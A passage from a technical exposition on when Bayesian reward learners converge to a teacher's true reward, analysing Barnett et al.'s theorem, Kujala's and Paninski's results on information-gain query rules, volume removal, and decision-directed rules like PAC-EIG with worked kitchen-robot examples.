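Barnett and colleagues use the same running total for reward learning in their Theorem 1. It states that the posterior over the weights converges to the true value as the number of random queries to Boltzmann-rational teachers with positive, finite β values grows. The learner must know each β, and the prior must be nonzero at the true weights. In the proof, they consider one rival at a time and identify the expected contribution of each answer as a KL divergence. They then argue that every contribution is positive in expectation and independent of the others, and conclude that the sum diverges.

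The theorem holds in the kind of setting the paper simulates, but the proof has gaps. One is the claim that every term is positive, which is false for any query that doesn't separate the two rewards. In the restaurant simulation, half of all random pairs have the same value for vegan options, so they can't separate two candidates that differ only in the weight on that feature. Another gap is that positive terms can have a finite sum, as they do for the queries (0, 1/n).

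Random queries make this gap easy to close. If the learner draws its queries from a fixed distribution that separates the true reward from each rival with positive probability, then for any one teacher the expected contribution per query is positive and the same in every round.

The teachers need a similar condition. Because β multiplies the reward gap, asking a series of teachers with β = 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on about (0, 1) is equivalent to asking a teacher with β = 1 about (0, 1/n) for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Every β in the series is positive and finite, but the total evidence is again only 0.159 nats. The theorem's wording allows such a series, but the algorithm rules it out because it uses a fixed, finite list of teachers with positive β values, and even the least informative of them contributes a positive amount of evidence on any separating query.

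The simulation's list of teachers includes one with β = 0, which the theorem excludes. This has little effect on the paper's selection rule, because that teacher answers at random, so querying it offers no expected improvement and the rule can choose it only in a tie. A learner that picks teachers at random will waste about one query in 21 on it, which slows convergence but doesn't prevent it.

The proof also calls the terms independent because they depend only on the likelihood and not on the learner's current belief. But the algorithm uses that belief to pick each teacher, so earlier answers affect later terms. The martingale argument does not require independence. Whatever has happened so far, the expected contribution of the next round is at least the same positive constant, and the random deviation from that expectation still averages zero.

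A subtler problem is that the proof only shows that the posterior density at each wrong w becomes negligible relative to the density at the true weights. This is enough for convergence when the set of candidates is finite, as it was in the simulation, which used discretised weights and drew the true weights from the same set. With continuous weights, it doesn't follow that the probability of being far from the truth goes to zero. For example, if all of a distribution's probability lies between 1 and 1 + 1/n after n answers, the density at any fixed point eventually becomes zero, but all the probability stays near 1.

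For linear rewards and logistic teachers, the belief concentrates near the true weights under the conditions above, for two reasons. Weights that are close together give similar probabilities to every answer, so checking a finite number of points is enough to cover the entire surface of a small ball around the true weights. The log-likelihood is also a concave function of the weights, so once it is lower by some amount at every point on the surface than at the centre, it is at least that much lower everywhere outside the ball. Weights very close to the true ones have almost the same log-likelihood per answer as the true weights, so if the prior gives them any probability, they end up with nearly all of it. For more general models, Kujala assumes that the parameter space is compact (for weights, closed and bounded) and that nearby parameters give similar log-likelihoods on every query at once.

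The theorem requires a finite list of teachers with positive β, random queries from a fixed distribution that separates every rival from the true reward function, and a prior that gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the true function. It also assumes that the answer model is correct; a wrong model changes what the log odds converge to.

### What the prior has to allow

The prior sets the starting point of the running total. If the robot initially gives A a probability of one in a million and B the rest, the log odds start at −13.8. Queries of the form (2, 1) add an average of 0.111 nats per answer, so they need about 125 answers to bring the log odds to zero. Queries of the form (4, 3) need about 14. A prior probability of zero corresponds to log odds of minus infinity, which no number of answers can overcome. For example, if the robot's prior only allows noise weights between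 −3 and 0, the robot will never come to believe that the teacher likes a little noise, however often the teacher chooses the noisier option.

With continuous weights, the prior can give the true weights zero probability, as long as every neighbourhood of them has positive probability. Statisticians express this condition by saying that the true weights lie in the prior's support, the smallest closed set that has probability 1. Barnett and colleagues' proof instead requires a nonzero density at the true weights, which is not quite right, because changing a density at one point changes no probabilities. According to Diaconis and Freedman's *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (1986), for independent data from a smooth model with finitely many parameters, the posterior is consistent exactly when the true parameter lies in the support. The support of a normal prior over the weights includes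 every weight vector.

Doob's theorem, from 1949, proves consistency with almost no assumptions about the model, but its guarantee is weaker. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives the full statement and proof. The theorem assumes that the data are independent draws from one distribution and that different parameters give different distributions. If the true parameter is drawn from the prior, the posterior concentrates on it with probability one.

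The posterior probability of any set of parameters is a martingale, so it converges to the probability of that set given the entire infinite sequence of data. That sequence determines the true parameter, because long-run frequencies determine the probabilities, which in turn determine the parameter. The limit is therefore 1 if the set contains the true parameter and 0 if it doesn't.

When a learner chooses its queries, the martingale step still works, but the infinite sequence of answers may no longer identify the true reward function. This can happen even when the queries are fixed in advance. *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* (2008) gives an example with independent but not identically distributed data in which the conclusion of Doob's theorem fails. The queries (0, 1/n) are a simple case of this failure, since an infinite sequence of answers to them is compatible with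 both A and B.

The theorem also doesn't cover an exceptional set of true parameters with prior probability zero. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) uses an example to show how weak this guarantee can be. If someone is certain that a parameter is 0, they will learn nothing when it is anything else, but the theorem still holds because every other value has prior probability zero. Miller replies that this is a fault of the prior. In a model with finitely many parameters, a prior density that is positive everywhere confines the failures to a set of zero volume. But he accepts that the theorem can't be used to determine whether the posterior is consistent at a particular parameter value.

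This limitation matters for rewards because people's preferences may be special cases. For example, a teacher who doesn't mind noise at all has a noise weight of exactly 0. Any prior with a density over the two weights gives probability zero to the line of such rewards, so Doob's theorem doesn't guarantee convergence for this teacher. The log-odds argument does, because it applies to each true reward separately.

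The same difference appears in regression. With a normal prior and normal errors, the posterior covariance shrinks to zero whenever λmin goes to infinity, so the belief concentrates for almost every truth under the prior. Lai and Wei's extra logarithm is part of what a guarantee for every truth requires.

### Rewards with infinitely many parameters

When a model has infinitely many parameters, having the truth in the prior's support does not guarantee that the posterior concentrates on it. Diaconis and Freedman describe an example, constructed by Freedman in 1963, of learning an unknown probability distribution over the positive integers. The true distribution is geometric, and the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of it. Yet as data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on a different geometric distribution. They also report that, in a topological sense, most combinations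 of prior and truth in this problem are inconsistent.

An ordinary neighbourhood of the truth can contain distributions that nearly match it on any finite list of integers but are badly wrong about large ones. Rare large observations then greatly reduce the likelihood of these distributions, and one further from the truth may fit the data better. Schwartz's theorem of 1965, which *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) contrasts with Doob's, therefore requires the prior to put some probability on distributions close to the truth in KL divergence. The expected log-likelihood of these distributions is only slightly below the truth's on each observation. For linear rewards with bounded features, ordinary closeness is enough, because a small change in the weights produces only a small KL divergence on every query.

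Diaconis and Freedman answered the objection that nobody would use a prior like the one in Freedman's example with a prior close to one that a statistician had proposed. The task is to estimate the centre of a set of measurements when the error distribution is also unknown. The centre has a normal prior, and the error distribution has a Dirichlet prior built around the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution. Dirichlet priors are a standard choice for unknown distributions.

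For some smooth, symmetric error distributions with three peaks, the estimate does not converge to the true centre, although the ordinary mean or median would. In large samples, the estimate is roughly a fixed distance above the centre about half the time and the same distance below it the other half. A learner risks this kind of inconsistency if it allows the reward to be an arbitrary function of a continuous state, or if it tries to learn an unrestricted error distribution along with the reward. A learner with a fixed number of weights and a known logistic answer model avoids it.

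## The guarantee for learners that choose the most informative query

A learner that seeks information has some protection against getting stuck, because as long as a rival keeps some probability, a query that separates it from the true reward has a positive information gain. For example, the kitchen robot with three candidates got stuck at 0.5 for each of A and C because it asked only (0, 1). At that point, the information gain is zero for (0, 1), 0.018 nats for (1, 0) and 0.050 nats for (2, 1). A robot that maximises information gain would switch to (2, 1), which separates A from C.

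Kujala used this observation to prove a convergence theorem. It covers any learner whose queries always provide at least a fixed fraction of the largest available information gain, and each query may depend on all earlier answers.

### A worked choice

Suppose only A and B are possible again, and the robot can set up just three queries. Their information gains, in nats, depend on how strongly the robot already believes in A:

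| Query x | Belief in A = 0.1 | Belief in A = 0.5 | Belief in A = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.006 |
| (2, 1) | 0.010 | 0.029 | 0.011 |

For both (0, 1) and (2, 1), the reward gap under A is 1 larger than the gap under B. The gaps are 1 and 0 for (2, 1), and −1 and −2 for (0, 1). Because the logistic curve is steeper near zero, the same difference in reward changes the answer probabilities more for (2, 1). The robot therefore chooses (2, 1) over (0, 1) at every belief between 0 and 1.

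Asking (0, 1) every time would also work, but more slowly. Its gain is between 56% and 74% of the gain from (2, 1), whatever the belief. Adding (4, 3) to the list would lower this fraction to about 8%, which is still a fixed fraction. A robot that switches to (1, 0) once its belief in A falls below 0.1 gets none of the available gain from then on and may never recover, as the previous section showed.

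### The theorem

Let W be the set of rewards that the learner considers possible, X the fixed set of available queries, and Iₜ(x) the information gain of query x after t answers. The theorem has four conditions:

1. Compactness: W is compact, which for weight vectors means closed and bounded.
2. Continuity: for every w in W and every ε > 0, all rewards w′ close enough to w satisfy |log p(y | w, x) − log p(y | w′, x)| < ε for every query x and every answer y.
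3. Separation: for any two different rewards in W, some query in X has different answer probabilities under them.
4. Informativeness: there is a number γ > 0 such that, from some round on, the learner's next query x satisfies Iₜ(x) ≥ γ · sup Iₜ, where sup Iₜ is the largest gain that any query in X offers or that queries in X can approach.

If the answer model is correct, for almost every true reward, the posterior probability of every neighbourhood of that reward tends to 1 with probability one. A learner that always finds the most informative query has γ = 1.

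Continuity is the most demanding of these conditions, because the same threshold for "close enough" must work for every query. The theorem states no explicit condition on the prior, but the words "almost any" imply one.

### How the proof works

The proof starts from the fact that, if the learner has a finite list of candidates, the expected total of its future information gains cannot exceed the entropy of its prior. For an even prior over A and B, that entropy is 0.693 nats, so on average no more than about 24 of the robot's answers, over an unlimited run, can come from queries at least as informative as (2, 1) is at even belief. Because gains are never negative and their expected total is finite, their actual total is finite with probability one. The gain of the query the learner asks must therefore tend to zero.

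With continuous weights, the total information gained has no such limit, because a learner can keep refining its estimate forever. Kujala therefore divides W into cells small enough that moving within a cell changes the log-probability of any answer by at most 2ε. Such cells exist by continuity, and finitely many of them cover W because it is compact. Each query's gain then splits into information about which cell contains the true reward and where in that cell it lies. The total information about the cell is limited as before, so the first part of the gain tends to zero. The second part never exceeds 2ε, because the answers hardly depend on the position within a cell. Since ε can be as small as one likes, the whole gain tends to zero.

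All this is true of any query rule, even one that always selects (1, 0) and never gains anything. The informativeness condition extends the conclusion to queries the learner does not ask, because the largest available gain is at most 1/γ times the gain of the chosen query and so also tends to zero.

When no available query offers much information, the belief must be narrow. For comparisons, a standard inequality gives

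Iₜ(x) ≥ 2 · Var( P(first | w, x) )

where the variance is taken over the learner's current belief about w. For (2, 1) at even belief, the probabilities are 0.731 and 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.027, and the actual gain is 0.029. If the gain is close to zero for every query, then nearly all the rewards that the learner still takes seriously give nearly the same answer probabilities everywhere. By separation, those rewards must be close together.

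Kujala proves this step by choosing a finite set of queries that together separate every pair of rewards. The argument that such a set exists doesn't cover pairs that are arbitrarily close together, and in general a finite set may not exist. The theorem still holds, because an infinite list of queries with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on can replace the finite set. Linear rewards with d weights don't need this correction, since d linearly independent queries separate every pair.

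The proof must also show that the posterior narrows around the true reward rather than a wrong one. It assumes that the true reward is drawn at random from the prior, so the distribution of the true reward given any set of answers is the posterior. When nearly all of the posterior lies in a small region, the true reward is very likely in that region. The distance between the centre of the posterior and the true reward therefore tends to zero in probability.

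Convergence in probability still allows the belief to move away from the true reward occasionally, as long as this becomes increasingly rare. It guarantees a subsequence, an infinite selection of rounds, along which the belief's average distance from the true reward tends to zero with probability one. The proof uses a martingale to extend this result to all rounds. For any fixed reward v, the average distance from v under the learner's belief is a martingale, so it converges to some limit. To show that this also holds when v is the true reward, Kujala first takes a countable set of rewards that comes arbitrarily close to every reward, because a result that holds with probability one for each reward can fail when it has to cover uncountably many at once. The average distance from the true reward therefore has a limit over all rounds, and that limit must be zero because the distance tends to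 zero along the selected rounds.

The proof does not track the log odds against any particular rival or show directly that the evidence against each rival adds up to infinity. For a rival with positive prior probability, however, the infinite total follows from the conclusion.

### "Almost any" true reward

As in Doob's theorem, the exceptions form a set with prior probability zero, because the proof treats the true reward as a draw from the prior. There are no exceptions if the list of candidates is finite and each has positive prior probability. But if the prior wrongly rules out a region of rewards, every reward in that region is an exception. The theorem needs no condition on the prior because it allows such exceptions. Even with a positive density over the weights, the exceptions could include every teacher who doesn't mind noise, since the line where the noise weight is zero has prior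 probability zero. If a special case like this can be identified in advance, the learner can give it its own prior probability, for example 10% spread along that line. The theorem then covers almost every point on the line.

Some convergence results for one-parameter logistic models don't average over a prior. In the Rasch model, which test designers use, a person of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b))). A reward learner has the same problem when it compares one option of unknown reward with others whose rewards it knows. *Nonlinear sequential designs for logistic item response theory models* (2009) shows that the ability estimate converges to the person's true ability if each question maximises the information at the current estimate.

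*Sequential Design for Computerized Adaptive Testing that Allows for Response Revision* (2015) gives a related result for its testing model, in which consistency does not depend on how the test selects its questions. The selection does affect how precise the estimate becomes. Every Rasch question separates every pair of abilities when ability is a single unknown number, so a test cannot waste its questions on an equivalent of (1, 0). When a learner has two or more weights to estimate, each comparison leaves some direction unexplored, and the query rule has to ensure that the learner covers all directions.

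### Checking the conditions for logistic rewards

For linear rewards and logistic teachers, the conditions come down to a few things that a designer can look up or enforce.

Compactness requires a bound on the weights, such as a maximum length R. Work on active learning often assumes one. *Near-Polynomially Competitive Active Logistic Regression* (2025), for instance, requires both a bounded parameter space and bounded data. A normal prior doesn't bound the weights. Kujala's extension to unbounded spaces doesn't apply either, because it requires bounded log-probabilities and the logistic model's are unbounded. The log-probability of the wrong answer is about −10 at a reward gap of 10 and about −1,000 at a gap of 1,000. To apply the theorem, a designer can truncate the normal prior at a large distance from zero, which changes little in practice if the true weights are well inside the cutoff.

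Continuity follows from the shape of the logistic curve. The logarithm of the logistic function never has a slope greater than 1, so

|log p(y | w, x) − log p(y | w′, x)| ≤ β · |(w − w′)·x| ≤ β · ‖w − w′‖ · ‖x‖

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. If β is finite and no feature difference is longer than some maximum, then close weights give close log-probabilities on every query. The longest feature difference in the kitchen example, (4, 3), has length 5. With β = 1, two weight vectors that are 0.01 apart therefore never differ by more than 0.05 in the log-probability of an answer.

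Separation is the span test from earlier, with β positive and known. Informativeness depends on the query rule.

An error-free teacher violates continuity. Compare the weights (1, −1) and (1, −1.01) on the query (1.005, 1), where the reward gaps are 0.005 and −0.005. A teacher with β = 1 answers "first" with probability 0.501 under one and 0.499 under the other. An error-free teacher answers "first" with probability 1 under one and 0 under the other, so the log-probabilities differ by an infinite amount. Bringing the two vectors closer doesn't help, because if the options can vary freely, some query will always give them reward gaps of opposite sign.

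The learner can still converge without continuity. If it has only one threshold to find and the teacher makes no errors, it can halve the range of possibilities with each answer, so the belief narrows very quickly. But every answer still brings 0.693 nats, so the gains do not tend to zero as the proof requires. If the learner has anything else to find out, it may keep asking about the threshold and never learn the rest.

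### An earlier lemma and two failures

Paninski (2005), in *Asymptotic Theory of Information-Theoretic Experimental Design*, had already given a consistency lemma for learners that choose the most informative query. The lemma also assumes a compact parameter space and separation. It replaces continuity with the stricter requirement that the log-probabilities under two parameters differ by at most a constant times the distance between the parameters. It also requires the set of log-likelihood functions, one for each query, to be compact, which ensures that a most informative query exists. The conference version, *Design of experiments via information theory*, omits this last requirement.

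Paninski's result is weaker than Kujala's in that the posterior converges only in probability, but stronger in that it applies to every true parameter whose neighbourhoods all have positive prior probability, not just to almost every parameter. For bounded logistic rewards with a closed and bounded set of queries, it would cover the teacher who doesn't mind noise. However, Paninski's appendix describes its proofs as sketches, and Kujala says they are incomplete and offers new ones.

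Paninski had to deal with the possibility that an information-seeking learner may neglect a rival for long periods. In one of his examples, the learner chooses between two queries. The first measures small differences near the truth well but can't distinguish the truth from a particular distant rival. The second can rule out that rival but reveals nothing about small differences. The learner almost always chooses the first. It chooses the second only when the rival's probability has become large compared with roughly 1/n, where n is the number of answers so far, and the number of times it does so grows only like the logarithm of n. The evidence against the rival still grows without limit, but the rival's probability falls far more slowly than it would with random queries.

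Paninski also gives two examples in which the learner always asks the most informative query but never learns the truth. In the first, adapted here to the kitchen robot with illustrative figures, the robot tries to learn how much noise the teacher tolerates in the morning and in the evening. It picks a time of day and a noise level, and asks whether the teacher would prefer a quieter method. The teacher has a noise threshold for each time of day. Below it, the teacher says yes or no at random. Above it, the teacher says yes 90% of the time in the morning and 70% in the evening. The robot knows these percentages, and has independent, continuous priors over the two thresholds.

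The best morning query is a noise level that, by the robot's current belief, has about a 54% chance of being above the morning threshold. It gives 0.102 nats, while the best evening query gives 0.021. The robot can always find another noise level with a 54% chance of being above the morning threshold, however precisely it has located that threshold, so the gain from the best morning query never falls. The robot therefore always asks about mornings and never learns anything about evenings. If it picked both the time and the noise level at random, it would learn both thresholds.

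This example satisfies three of Kujala's four conditions: the thresholds lie in a bounded range, some query separates any two different pairs of thresholds, and γ = 1. It violates the fourth, continuity. Two morning thresholds on either side of a noise level give "yes" probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, whose logarithms differ by 0.59 no matter how close the thresholds are. A smooth response curve would shrink the gain from morning queries as the robot's belief narrowed, until an evening query became the better choice. The same would happen if the robot considered only a finite grid of thresholds, a remedy Paninski proposes.

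His other example needs no jump in the answer probabilities. Suppose the robot has to learn, for each dish on an endless list, whether the teacher likes it. The teacher likes each dish with probability 0.5, independently of the others, and answers each question correctly with probability 0.731. A question about a new dish gives 0.111 nats of information. A second question about the same dish gives only 0.088, because the first answer has already reduced the robot's uncertainty. So the robot asks about each dish only once, and its belief that the teacher likes that dish stays at 0.731 or 0.269.

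Compactness and continuity can't both hold here. Two different lists of likes and dislikes disagree about at least one dish, and for that dish the log-probabilities of an answer differ by 1. So no two lists are close in the sense continuity requires, and an infinite set in which no two members are close is not compact. If there were only finitely many dishes, the robot would eventually run out of new ones and return to those it had already asked about.

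An information-seeking learner can sometimes learn an unknown with infinitely many parts. *A supermartingale approach to Gaussian process based sequential design of experiments* (2016) proves consistency for a broad class of rules that reduce uncertainty step by step when the unknown is a function. The learner models the function with a Gaussian process, a prior that makes the values at nearby points similar, so one observation also gives information about nearby points. When the robot judges each dish independently, an observation of one dish gives it no information about the others. The proof relies on the remaining uncertainty being a supermartingale, a sequence whose expected next value is never higher than its present one.

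### What the fixed fraction allows

Finding the most informative query exactly is often impractical, and the condition doesn't require it when γ is below 1. A search that reliably finds a query with at least half of the largest gain satisfies the condition with γ = 0.5. A learner that takes the teacher's time into account also satisfies it, if the times don't vary too much. Suppose a robot maximises information gain per second, and every query takes the teacher between 2 and 10 seconds on average. The query it picks then has at least a fifth of the largest gain, since otherwise the most informative query would have a higher gain per second even if it took 10 seconds and the chosen query took 2. Kujala uses the condition to cover learners that account for time in this way.

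The theorem needs a small extension to cover random search. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), the learner draws a pool of random pairwise queries in each round, scores them by information gain, and asks the best one. Sometimes every query in the pool is poor, so there may be no single γ that holds in every round. The proof still works if each pool has at least some fixed chance of containing a query with at least a fixed fraction of the largest gain. The gain averaged over the random draws is then also at least a fixed fraction of the largest gain, and the limit on total information applies to that average too.

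The same reasoning covers a learner that picks a query at random with a fixed probability ε and otherwise follows some other rule, provided that the random queries come from a fixed distribution that gives every separating query in a finite list a positive probability. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* uses this method, called ε-greedy exploration, to meet the conditions of its own convergence theorem. The paper says that convergence had not previously been proved for adaptively chosen comparisons. Kujala's theorem had already established it for bounded rewards and queries chosen by information gain, but that theorem does not cover the paper's new query rules, which aim at an accurate ranking.

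A learner may also want to do well at its task while it learns. Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity is Knowledge*, study a rule that maximises c times the information gain minus an expected penalty, where c expresses how much the learner values information. They consider a discrete set of parameters and require c to be large enough that, for some query, the information outweighs the penalty. They also require the wrong parameters, weighted by their current probabilities, to predict a higher penalty than the true one by at least a margin m on every query asked. To bring the expected probability of all wrong parameters down to ε, it is then enough to ask

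c · H₀ / (m · ε)

queries, where H₀ is the entropy of the prior and c and m are the largest and smallest values over the run. Unlike Kujala's theorem, this gives an actual number. But a learner that cares only about information has no penalties, so m is zero and the bound is infinite.

### What the fixed fraction does not allow

The informativeness condition compares the chosen query with every query in a fixed set X. A learner that picks the best query from a shrinking pool may satisfy the condition relative to that pool and still fail to learn. For example, if the robot's simulator can at some point produce only equally noisy options, (1, 0) becomes the best query available, and the robot can ask it forever with γ = 1 relative to the remaining pool. That pool fails the separation condition. The queries (0, 1/n) cause the same problem more gradually. Each one separates A from B, but as n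 grows, their gains become a vanishing fraction of the gain from (0, 1).

The condition also refers to the true information gain, calculated from the exact posterior, but practical learners estimate both. Like much of the literature, *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) represents the posterior by a set of sampled weights. *Internal Pluralism* draws its samples with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits each parameter value in proportion to its posterior probability if run long enough. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* develops an approximate way to sample neural network parameters so that learners can use information gain with neural networks too.

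A learner that uses samples to choose queries can miss a rival. If B has a probability of 0.001 and the learner draws 100 independent samples, there is a 90% chance that none of them is B. Every query then appears to have zero gain, and the learner may choose any of them, including (1, 0). As B's probability falls, B appears in the samples less often, so the learner can't guarantee any fixed fraction of the available gain, even on average. The learner may still converge, but the theorem no longer guarantees that it will.

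Errors in the update are more serious, because they can move the belief towards the wrong reward. With the simplified answer model that Biyik, Anari and Sadigh use to speed up sampling, the answer "first" to (2, 1) leaves the odds between A and B unchanged, but "second" divides the odds on A by 2.72. The exact update would offset this drop by raising the odds on A after "first". Suppose the robot can ask only the three queries in the table at the start of this section, and calculates their information gains correctly from its current belief. It will always ask (2, 1). Even if the teacher's reward is A, 27% of the answers will be "second", and the robot will become certain of B.

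## Query rules that stop before the reward is known

Many reward learners choose queries by a measure other than information gain. Some of these measures favour useless queries or fall to zero while several rewards are still plausible. Kujala's theorem may not cover such learners, but the log-odds test still applies, so the evidence against every rival reward must add up to infinity for the learner to converge.

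### Volume removal

Sadigh and colleagues chose their driving comparisons by volume removal. The volume is the learner's total belief before rescaling. It starts at 1, and each answer multiplies every candidate's share by the probability of that answer under that candidate. The rule picks the query for which the less effective of the two answers removes the most volume. Stanford ILIAD write the quantity to maximise as

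min{ E[1 − P(first | w, x)], E[1 − P(second | w, x)] }

with the averages taken over the current belief. These averages are simply the learner's predicted probabilities of "second" and "first". The smaller one is therefore at most 0.5, and it reaches 0.5 whenever the learner considers both answers equally likely.

This makes sense for a teacher who never errs, because each answer then eliminates all the weights that would have produced the other answer. With a logistic teacher, however, a comparison of two identical options also scores 0.5, the highest possible score. Every candidate gives each answer a probability of 0.5, so either answer removes half the volume by halving every candidate's share. Rescaling then restores the learner's previous belief.

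The table gives the scores for the kitchen robot at even belief with β = 1. Stanford ILIAD also use the simplified answer model described earlier, the smaller of 1 and exp(w·x), and the third column gives the scores under that model.

| Query x | Volume score, logistic model | Volume score, simplified model | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), identical options | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| (4, 3) | 0.425 | 0.316 | 0.208 |
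| (2, 1) | 0.384 | 0 | 0.029 |
| (1, 0) | 0.269 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.194 | 0 | 0.018 |

Forbidding identical options doesn't solve the problem. If the robot can ask only (1, 0) and (0, 1), the less likely answer to (1, 0) has probability 0.269 at every belief. For (0, 1) that probability is 0.269 under A and 0.119 under B, so (0, 1) has a lower score unless the robot is certain of A. A robot that uses volume removal will ask (1, 0) forever and stay at a belief of 0.5.

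Volume removal ranks two-answer queries only by how unpredictable the answer is. Unlike information gain, it doesn't subtract the noise in the teacher's answer, so it can't distinguish a query whose answer depends on the unknown reward from one the teacher answers at random. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues report in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* that Bıyık and colleagues argue for maximising information gain because it takes fewer queries than volume removal and produces queries that are easier to answer.

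The simplified model happens to avoid the worst case, because it gives both answers to a comparison of identical options the value 1, so neither answer removes anything. But the score is now positive only if some candidates prefer the first option and others prefer the second, so the robot has no reason to ask (2, 1) or (0, 1), although both separate A from B. The simplified update can also drive the belief towards the wrong candidate, as in the example at the end of the previous section.

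Stanford ILIAD prove an approximation theorem for two of their methods of choosing queries in batches of b. With either method, the learner removes at least 1 − ε times as much volume as the best adaptive strategy, after sending b·ln(1/ε) times as many queries. With b = 10, the size in their experiments, and ε = 0.05, that is about 30 times as many. The proof relies on an earlier result for single queries. Both methods always include the single best query in the batch, and the proof uses the worst case, in which the other b − 1 queries remove nothing.

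The theorem doesn't account for three sources of error: the learner searches only a sample of the possible queries, it represents its belief by sampled weights and optimises imperfectly, and it uses the simplified answer model in place of the logistic one. The third matters most here because, under the logistic model that the theorem assumes, comparing identical options is an optimal strategy. Ten such comparisons remove 99.9% of the volume but leave the belief unchanged. The theorem therefore can't imply that the belief concentrates on any reward, including the true one.

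In Stanford ILIAD's simulations, the learners approached the true reward as measured by alignment, the cosine of the angle between the true weights and the average weights in the posterior. An alignment of 1 means that the average weights have the right direction, but their scale may still be wrong, since (1, −1) and (2, −2) are perfectly aligned.

### Unpredictable demonstrations

The same confusion between an unpredictable answer and an informative one occurs when the teacher gives demonstrations. Here the learner chooses a starting state as its query, and the teacher shows what they would do from there. Bajgar and colleagues examine a rule by Kweon and colleagues (2023) that starts the demonstration where the learner finds the teacher's actions hardest to predict.

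The counterexample is a small grid with a "jail" square that nobody can leave. Every action in jail has the same result, so a Boltzmann-rational teacher picks among them at random, and the learner can't predict the choice however much it knows. The rule therefore requests a demonstration from jail every time, and the learner gains no information. In the same environment, rules based on information gain found an optimal policy (a rule for what to do in each state) within 10 demonstrations in all 16 runs. The rule also failed on an 8 × 8 grid with random rewards and no jail, where it stopped making significant progress after about 50 queries because it kept returning to squares where several actions were about equally good.

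An older rule, by Lopes and colleagues (2009), chooses the state where the learner is most uncertain about the teacher's action probabilities. This avoids the jail, where those probabilities are known, but it can choose a state where the learner already knows which action is better. Bajgar and colleagues give an example with two states and β = 2. In the first state, the first action has a reward of 5 or 7, with equal probability, and the second has a reward of 1, so the learner knows that the first is better. In the second state, each action independently has a reward of 3 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1, so the learner doesn't know which is better. Under the rule, the first state scores 1.0 and the second 0.86, so the learner asks about the first.

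Bajgar and colleagues present this as a poor choice for a learner that wants to act well, but it is also a poor choice for learning the reward. The learner is uncertain about the first state, but demonstrations there barely reduce that uncertainty. If the actions differ only in their immediate rewards, the teacher picks the better action in the first state with probability 0.9997 in one case and 0.99999 in the other, so one demonstration gives about 0.0001 nats of information, against 0.059 nats in the second state. If the teacher keeps choosing the better action, the learner will need about 2,800 demonstrations before the first state's score falls below the second's.

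### Asking only what affects the decision

Some rules deliberately ignore parts of the reward. Lindner and colleagues observe that a learner usually uses the reward to choose a policy, and much of the reward may not affect that choice. In their example, a robot has four moves in which to collect food for someone whose tastes it doesn't know. Two routes could be best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the choice between them depends only on how the person rates the apple and the corn. A learner trying to learn the whole reward would ask about all four foods, but this robot needs only two queries.

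Lindner and colleagues call their method information-directed reward learning. In each round, the learner:

1. draws several rewards from its posterior and computes a good policy for each, which gives a set of candidate policies;
2. finds the two candidates whose difference in expected return is most uncertain;
3. asks the query that gives the most information about that difference.

The expected return of a policy is f·r, where r lists the reward of each state and f lists how often the policy is expected to visit each state, with later visits discounted. The difference between two policies is (f₁ − f₂)·r, so any state that both visit equally often drops out. Suppose the robot's beliefs about the four foods are independent, each with variance 1, and the person gives exact ratings. The difference between the two routes then has variance 2. A rating for the apple reduces this variance to 1,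 and a rating for the corn then reduces it to 0. Ratings for the cherry and the pear don't affect it.

The method does not directly identify the best policy, because tracking a probability for every possible policy is impractical and distinguishing policies with almost the same return is of little use.

Rules of this kind can stop before they have separated the true reward from every rival. If the kitchen robot's only decision is between options that differ by (3, 1), every reward it samples leads to the same policy. The robot then has no difference in policy to investigate, so it stops querying with a belief of 0.5 in each candidate.

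Under PAC-EIG, Bajgar and colleagues' main rule, learning can stop once the learner's policy is "probably approximately correct" (PAC). This means that, under the learner's posterior, the policy's regret (the return it loses compared with the best policy) is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For every state and action, the rule sorts the possible loss from taking the learner's current choice instead of that action into three classes: none, less than ε(1 − γ), or at least ε(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. It then selects the demonstration that gives the most information about these classes.

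If no policy meets the criterion, then in some state the learner's choice has a probability of at least δ/S of losing ε(1 − γ) or more, where S is the number of states. The teacher would act differently in that state depending on whether the learner's choice was right, so watching the teacher there gives at least a minimum amount of information:

δ(1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))² / (4A²(A − 1)³S)

where A is the number of actions. The total information about the classes can't exceed their initial entropy, which is at most log(3)·S·A·(A − 1). Dividing this entropy by the minimum gain bounds the expected number of demonstrations before the criterion is met. Kujala's proof uses the same limit on total information, but here the limit applies to what the learner needs to know about its decisions rather than to the reward.

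The bound is finite but extremely loose. With 100 states, four actions, γ = 0.9, β = 4 and ε = δ = 0.1, it comes to about 1.5 trillion demonstrations. In an experiment on a 10 × 10 grid with β = 4, a variant that weights each state by how often the policy visits it met the criterion for ε = δ = 0.1 within 50 demonstrations. The theorem is useful because it shows that the query rule cannot get stuck the way the action-entropy rule does in the jail example.

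Bajgar and colleagues also tested Reward-EIG, which maximises information about the reward itself. On the 10 × 10 grid, where the robot could start from only two squares, the weighted variant of PAC-EIG had much lower regret than Reward-EIG. Without the weighting, PAC-EIG did about as well as Reward-EIG, so the advantage came from ignoring squares the robot would rarely visit. On the 8 × 8 grid, where the robot could start anywhere, the rules aimed at rewards and at regret did about equally well on both measures. A decision-directed learner therefore leaves more of the reward unknown when the robot's task uses less of it.

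Convergence to the best policy is a weaker result than convergence to the reward, because it applies only to the task at hand. A belief concentrated near the true weights lets a robot choose well in any later task with the same features. A robot that stopped at 0.5 because it only faced options differing by (3, 1) is no better prepared for options differing by (4, 3) than when it started. If the robot's task never changes, the questions it skipped would have wasted the teacher's time.

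### When learning has a cost

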